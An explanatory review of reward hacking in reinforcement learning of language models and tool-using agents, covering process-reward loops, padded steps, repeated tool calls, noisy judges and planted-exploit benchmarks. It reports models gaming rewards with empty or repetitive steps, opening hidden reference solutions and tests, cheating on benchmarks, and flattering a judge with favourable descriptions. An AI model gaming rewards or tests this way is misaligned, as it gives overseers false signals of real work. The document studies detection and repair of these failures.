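Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. *Clip* replaces a score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.12 loses 0.78. No step can earn a positive reward, so no cycle can either. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step, and drops the score of the last step. When the rewards are summed over the solution, all the scores cancel except that of the first step.

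The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always picks its most likely next word.

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 |
| Plus process rewards, after one pass through the data | 11.16 |
| Plus normalized process rewards, after two passes | 29.66 |
| Plus normalized process rewards, after five passes | 12.36 |
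| Plus Clip | 30.30 |
| Plus Delta | 30.68 |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The plain sum does a lot of damage, and the repairs clearly prevent it. But the repaired schemes improve on rewarding correct answers alone by less than one point, so these results are much better evidence about the loop than about the value of process rewards.

Delta resembles the advice about actions described earlier, with the negative of the step's score as its potential. From any point in a solution, the remaining return is the next step's score plus the reward for a correct answer. Training therefore still favours a high-scoring next step, and could repeatedly favour an empty step scored 0.98 over a useful one scored 0.94. The much larger reward for correct answers counteracts this once delay starts to reduce successes, and training stayed stable in these experiments.

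A length penalty was less reliable. Gao and colleagues inserted repeated or meaningless steps into correct solutions and compared the returns. With a constant penalty per step, the padded solutions could still score higher. The cycle condition predicts this, since the penalty must exceed the score of the best empty step to stop padding from raising the return.

### The minimum instead of the sum

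Cheng and colleagues score a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of by the sum of its step scores. Adding steps can never raise the minimum, so an agent cannot increase its score by repeating a loop.

Qwen2.5 models were trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a process reward model to score each step of a solution. When training used the sum of the step rewards, it collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. The process reward model gave higher rewards to steps that planned a solution than to steps that carried it out, so the trained model learned to plan without solving anything. When training used the minimum step reward instead, it was stable for more than 200 steps and the average benchmark score rose to 49.3.

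In practice, the method uses a weighted average in which low scores count far more, so padding with empty steps can still raise the reward slightly. If an empty step scores 0.1 higher than the worst step, adding ten such steps raises the average by nearly 0.08 at the chosen setting. But the average can never exceed the highest single score, which limits the gain from padding in a way that a sum does not.

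The minimum creates the opposite incentive, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. At step 270, the model began to exploit the process rewards by giving irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you", or empty ones. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used process rewards alone. When they also checked final answers on a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable and the average reached 53.3.

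### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues estimate how often a separate model, the *prover*, would solve the problem if it continued from just before a step and from just after it. The change is the step's process reward. A step that only repeats what the solution already contains should leave the prover's chances about the same, so its reward is about zero.

These differences cancel when summed over a solution, leaving 1 if the final answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong, minus the prover's chance of success at the start, so the prover's chance of success is a potential. Instead of using this sum, the training method credits each step with its own progress plus the model's estimated chance of eventual success. A step that spoils the work therefore gets no credit for the progress made in repairing it.

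Another experiment rewarded the prover's chance of solving the problem instead of the change in that chance. The model then began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", because a strong prover could solve the problem as easily after this step as before it. In the printed examples, the phrase occurs once per answer and an attempt at the solution follows, so the model is rewarded for padding but does not repeat it in a loop.

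Two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, ended up more than 7 percent more accurate when trained with rewards for progress than when trained with a reward model that scored only complete solutions. They also needed about a sixth as much training to reach the accuracy achieved with that reward model. The choice of prover matters because a prover that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails gives almost every step a reward of zero.

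### Rewards for tool use

The strongest evidence of repetition in tool-using agents comes from two 2026 studies. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter coding agent. They rewarded it for solving the task and for completing each stage of a plan, which a language model partly judged, and penalized it for useless tool calls, such as repeating the same command.

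Without the penalty, the agent learned to perform actions just to satisfy the judge. For instance, if a stage called for repeated attempts at a fix, an agent could rerun the same test command. After 30 training steps, the agent repeated commands 66.8 percent more often than before training. It solved 49.4 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while an agent trained with the penalty solved 56.0 percent and hardly repeated commands at all.

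Wang and colleagues made this third reward a pure penalty so that the agent could not gain reward from it. The repetition is still not quite a reward loop, because a stage earns the same reward however many commands it contains. An extra command helps only if it makes the judge's verdict more favorable.

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a model to answer chemistry questions with tools. One version of the reward measured only the share of necessary tool calls that the agent made. With this reward, the agent averaged 18.33 calls per question, although 3.15 were enough on average, and about half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. In 97 percent of runs, it used up its budget without answering. Rewards that also penalized unnecessary calls reduced the average to between 3.06 and 3.16, and every run ended with an answer.

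This scheme also gave no reward for repeating a necessary call, but it did not penalize the repetition. Nor did it penalize never answering, because the reward ignored the answer. A search for positive cycles would miss this kind of failure, which requires a penalty for extra steps to prevent.

Other designers tie the process reward to the outcome. *OpenReward* (2025) rewards tool use only if the agent's final judgment is correct. Without this condition, the agent searched too much, and with only an outcome reward, it searched too little. *MUA-RL* (2025) drops process rewards and gives 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor for each earlier turn and penalizes repeated answers.

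Process rewards can also fail without a loop. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, found that simple rewards for each turn reduced performance on customer service tasks by up to 14 percentage points. They traced the drop to rewards that did not separate good runs from bad ones in the direction training needed.

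There is little direct evidence of reward-earning loops in current agents. Gao and colleagues' case is clear, but it involves a small model from 2024 without tools. In the two 2026 studies, the reward caused or allowed repetition, but agents did not earn reward for each cycle, and none of these studies reports an agent that breaks and repairs its own work for reward. Potential-based rewards for agents have also been studied more in theory than in experiments, as Yi and Song's own experiments reward only the final result. The gap may be partly due to what researchers measure. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that most evaluations focus on final success, so an agent that loops before finishing would still pass.

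### Repetition without a reward

Language models also repeat themselves for reasons unrelated to reward. A model that always picks the most likely next word can repeat the same sentence over and over. An agent can also get stuck, for example by retrying a command without identifying why it fails.

The simplest check is to run the same model before training, with the same tools and settings. In Dariani and colleagues' tests, 85 percent of untrained Qwen-2.5-7B's calls matched a necessary tool. Training on the incomplete reward lowered this precision to 20 percent, so the reward is the likely cause. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of only 37 percent, which an auditor who saw only its transcripts could easily have mistaken for an effect of the reward. Training on the better reward raised it to 95 percent.

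A second check is to train again without the suspected bonus, as Wang and colleagues did with their penalty. The auditor can also add up the rewards for one lap. If another lap earns nothing, the reward doesn't encourage the repetition, though it may permit it.

Counting similar calls isn't enough, because some retries are useful. In one of Dariani and colleagues' runs, a call failed because the model had misspelled an argument's name. The model read the error message, corrected the name, and repeated the call.

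Rewards can also reinforce repetition that began by accident. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, training collapsed at step 365, a few steps after the first long, highly repetitive answers passed the correctness check. Giving no reward to answers flagged by a repetition detector helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a related failure in research agents, whose tool calls can collapse into a narrow or repetitive pattern when rewards depend only on the format and the answer.

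### Budgets and missing discounts

Training runs for language models have limits on steps and on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Cheng and colleagues, and Yi and Song, analyse their rewards without discounting. Without discounting, the goal reward needed to outweigh a positive loop grows with these limits, as it grows with γ in discounted training.

The token limit changes which loop is best. Suppose a sensible step takes 40 tokens and scores 0.98, and an empty one takes 2 tokens and scores 0.12. The sensible step earns about 0.025 per token and the empty one 0.06. If tokens run out before steps do, training should therefore favor very short steps, even at low scores. This could explain the single words and emoji in Gao and colleagues' experiment. An auditor should divide a loop's reward by the amount it uses of whichever resource runs out first.

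### Rewards compared within a group

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs the agent several times on the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each run's total, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every step of the run.

Subtracting the average total reward across runs of the same task cancels potential-based shaping completely if the potential is zero at the end of each run. The bonuses in every run then add up to the same total, the negative of the starting potential. They can't create a loop, but they can't speed up learning either. To have any effect, they must be credited to individual steps or turns.

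Dividing by the standard deviation causes a more serious problem. Suppose all eight runs in a group fail, but one makes a lap that earns 0.1. Its normalized score is about 2.65. A lap worth 0.001 would get the same normalized score, and so would the only success in another group of eight. Reducing the weight of a bonus therefore gives little protection on tasks that the agent always fails.

Wang and colleagues use process rewards on tasks where every run fails, because the outcome alone gives no signal there. They also use them on tasks where at least 75 percent of runs succeed, but not on tasks in between. Without their penalty for useless calls, small rewards for such calls could have a large effect on training on the failed tasks.

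The way a program assigns credit within a run also affects which actions it encourages. *UserRL* (2025) compares several schemes, including *reward-to-go*, which credits each turn with the discounted rewards that follow it. In the break-and-repair example, the edit that breaks a test would get credit for the discounted 0.1 reward from the later repair. Crediting each turn only with its own reward would encourage the repair but not the breakage.

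Even the baseline subtracted from rewards can change how many steps a model takes. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the other solutions' average reward per step from each step's reward. Among solutions with the same total reward, those with more steps then lost more, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that GRPO's estimates are unstable over many turns, and instead trains a separate value estimate, treating each turn as one step.

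### Judges that disagree with themselves

A language model that judges an agent's work may score the same files differently each time. If the score is used as a potential, subtracting the stored score prevents false gains, as it does with camera noise. Rewarding each new best score doesn't prevent them. If scores for unchanged work vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 100 scores is expected to be about 0.25 above the average, assuming a normal distribution. An agent could collect this extra reward by repeatedly requesting judgments of the same work.

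An agent can also raise the score of a judge that reads the transcript, and therefore the potential, by describing its work more favourably without changing any files. If scores stay between 0 and 1, the agent can gain at most 1 this way, and setting the potential to zero at the end cancels the gain.

*CM2* (2026) makes judgments more stable by replacing open-ended scores with checklists of yes-or-no questions, each tied to evidence in the transcript. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* limits each score to between 0 and 1, and warns that shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1 percent of the model's outputs are malformed or out of range. The problem arises when a program skips a failed score or requests a new one between adding a state's score to the reward and subtracting it.

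### Measuring detection with planted exploits

To measure how well a detector works, an auditor needs runs in which it is known whether the agent used an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) provides such runs by planting exploits in text-based games and recording when an agent uses one. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) apply the idea to 89 command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*.

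Each task has an extra folder with the reference solution and the tests used to grade the agent's work. A program records every time the agent opens these files, so nobody has to interpret the transcript. Roth and colleagues tested five models with five sets of instructions. For three of those sets, the table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the files.

| Model | No warning (%) | General warning against exploits (%) | Told not to read the folder (%) |
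|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 16.3 |

These rates are lower bounds on reward hacking, because the recorder detects only planted exploits. They also measure access rather than deception. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

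Neither planted exploit is a loop, because an agent gains nothing by reading the solution again. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. The access rates are also poor predictors of how often models use other exploits. On a benchmark where passing the tests requires violating the instructions, four of these models cheated in 78 to 100 percent of tasks, and on another benchmark they cheated in at most 2 percent. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on the first benchmark.

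The same method could test how well a detector finds reward loops. A designer could plant the faulty test bonus from the break-and-repair example and record each time it is awarded. A second award for the same test would mark a completed loop, and a detector that reads only the transcripts could be scored against this record. Roth and colleagues tested finished models, but this experiment would have to train agents on the bonus, because an undisclosed bonus would not affect the behavior of a model that has already been trained.
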